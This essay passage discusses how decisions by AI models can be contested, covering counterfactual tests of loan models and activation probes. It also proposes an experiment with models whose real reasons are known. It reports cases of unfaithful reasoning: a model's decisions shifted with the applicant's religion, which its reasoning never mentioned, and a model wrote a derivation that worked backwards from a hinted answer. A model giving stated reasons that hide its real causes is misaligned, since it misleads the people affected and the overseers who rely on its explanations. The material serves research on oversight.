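A second system can test the stated reason. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) describes a challenger, either a person or another AI system, who can contest a model's behaviour, its reasoning about one case, or the model as a whole. Contesting its behaviour is the simplest of the three. The second system resubmits the man's application with only the postcode changed, then with only the debts changed, and shows the officer the results. She doesn't have to trust the second system, because she can repeat the test herself.

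Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) and tried it on seven models that made decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. One AI model read 30 applications and suggested details that might affect the decision. The system then wrote two versions of many applications that differed in one of these details. It flagged a detail if changing it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model's reasoning gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

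In one loan application, changing a single sentence about religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model didn't mention religion either time. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the reversed decisions.

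This is the best evidence that the man's case could happen, but it doesn't show that religion decided any particular application. Each model ran only once on each version, and its answer to the same file may vary between runs. An effect of 3.7 points also leaves most decisions unchanged. To contest one refusal, the second system would have to run that person's file many times. If the model refused the man in 18 of 20 runs with his own postcode and in 3 of 20 with another, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

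Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on biases they had planted. They instructed a model to favour or penalise certain details, and either to hide this in its reasoning or to state it openly. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 that the model stated. However, it can find only influences that a person or system proposes for testing. Changing one detail can also change what the rest of the file suggests. For example, a new postcode may imply a more valuable house.

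An outsider who can't submit altered files may still be able to compare past decisions. For each statement used to justify a decision, Zhou and Joachims measured how many of all the defendants it described had received that decision. They did this for COMPAS and for their own system that sorted people by race, then allowed statements to mention race as well.

| System | Agreement without race | Agreement with race allowed |
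|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67% | 69% |
| System that sorted people by race | 62% | 92% |

The two systems looked fairly similar until the statements could mention race, which made them fit the racist system's decisions far better. This comparison requires only the system's decisions and the facts of each case, not an explanation from whoever runs it. But Zhou and Joachims found no clear threshold for deciding when a system is discriminatory, and a subtler bias would produce a smaller improvement in fit.

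### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote what looked like a normal derivation ending in 4. Tracing its activations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A second system could have used this evidence to show the judge that the derivation was not how the model got its answer.

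Simpler tools can sometimes detect this kind of influence. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises a study that used probes, small programs trained to recognise patterns in activations. Probes applied after a model had finished its chain of thought were better at predicting whether it had used a hint than an AI model that read the whole text.

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model used it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore intervened on a model while it looked for security flaws in computer code. When they suppressed a pattern in its activations that was associated with reporting a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so the stated reason seems to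 have played some part, but the evidence is weak. In another experiment, they looked for a compact internal cause for answers that had changed after a hint from an authority, and found none in seven analyses. The cause might have been spread across the model, or the tools might have missed a compact one.

Internal evidence is also harder for a human to judge. The officer can rerun an altered application, but she can't check a claim about activations without trusting the second system's tools. Having a system describe the activations in ordinary language doesn't solve this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers score such descriptions by how well the activations can be reconstructed from them. A description could score well and sound like an explanation without giving the cause of the decision.

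### Models with known causes

No published experiment seems to have had a second system show a human judge either kind of evidence. To run such an experiment, researchers would need models whose real reasons they already knew. They could train some loan models to rely on postcodes and others to rely on debts, and have all of them cite the applicant's debts when they refuse a loan. The explanation would then be faithful only for the models that rely on debts.

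Loan officers would say whether they thought the debts were the real reason, and then predict the model's decisions on ten new applications. One group would hear a second system argue from the file alone. Another would also see what the model decided when the second system changed the application, and a third would see all of this plus evidence from the model's activations. About 150 judgments in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in correct answers from 60% to 75%, but more judgments would be needed if each officer judged several models.

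Argument alone probably wouldn't help much, since the argument about debts is equally good whichever model made the decision. If it did help, justifications would be more informative about causes than the loan example suggests. If altered applications helped, lenders could let challengers submit them and still keep the model's workings private. Internal evidence would be worth the extra work if it revealed causes that nobody had thought to test. The researchers would also have to count how often officers rejected a faithful explanation.
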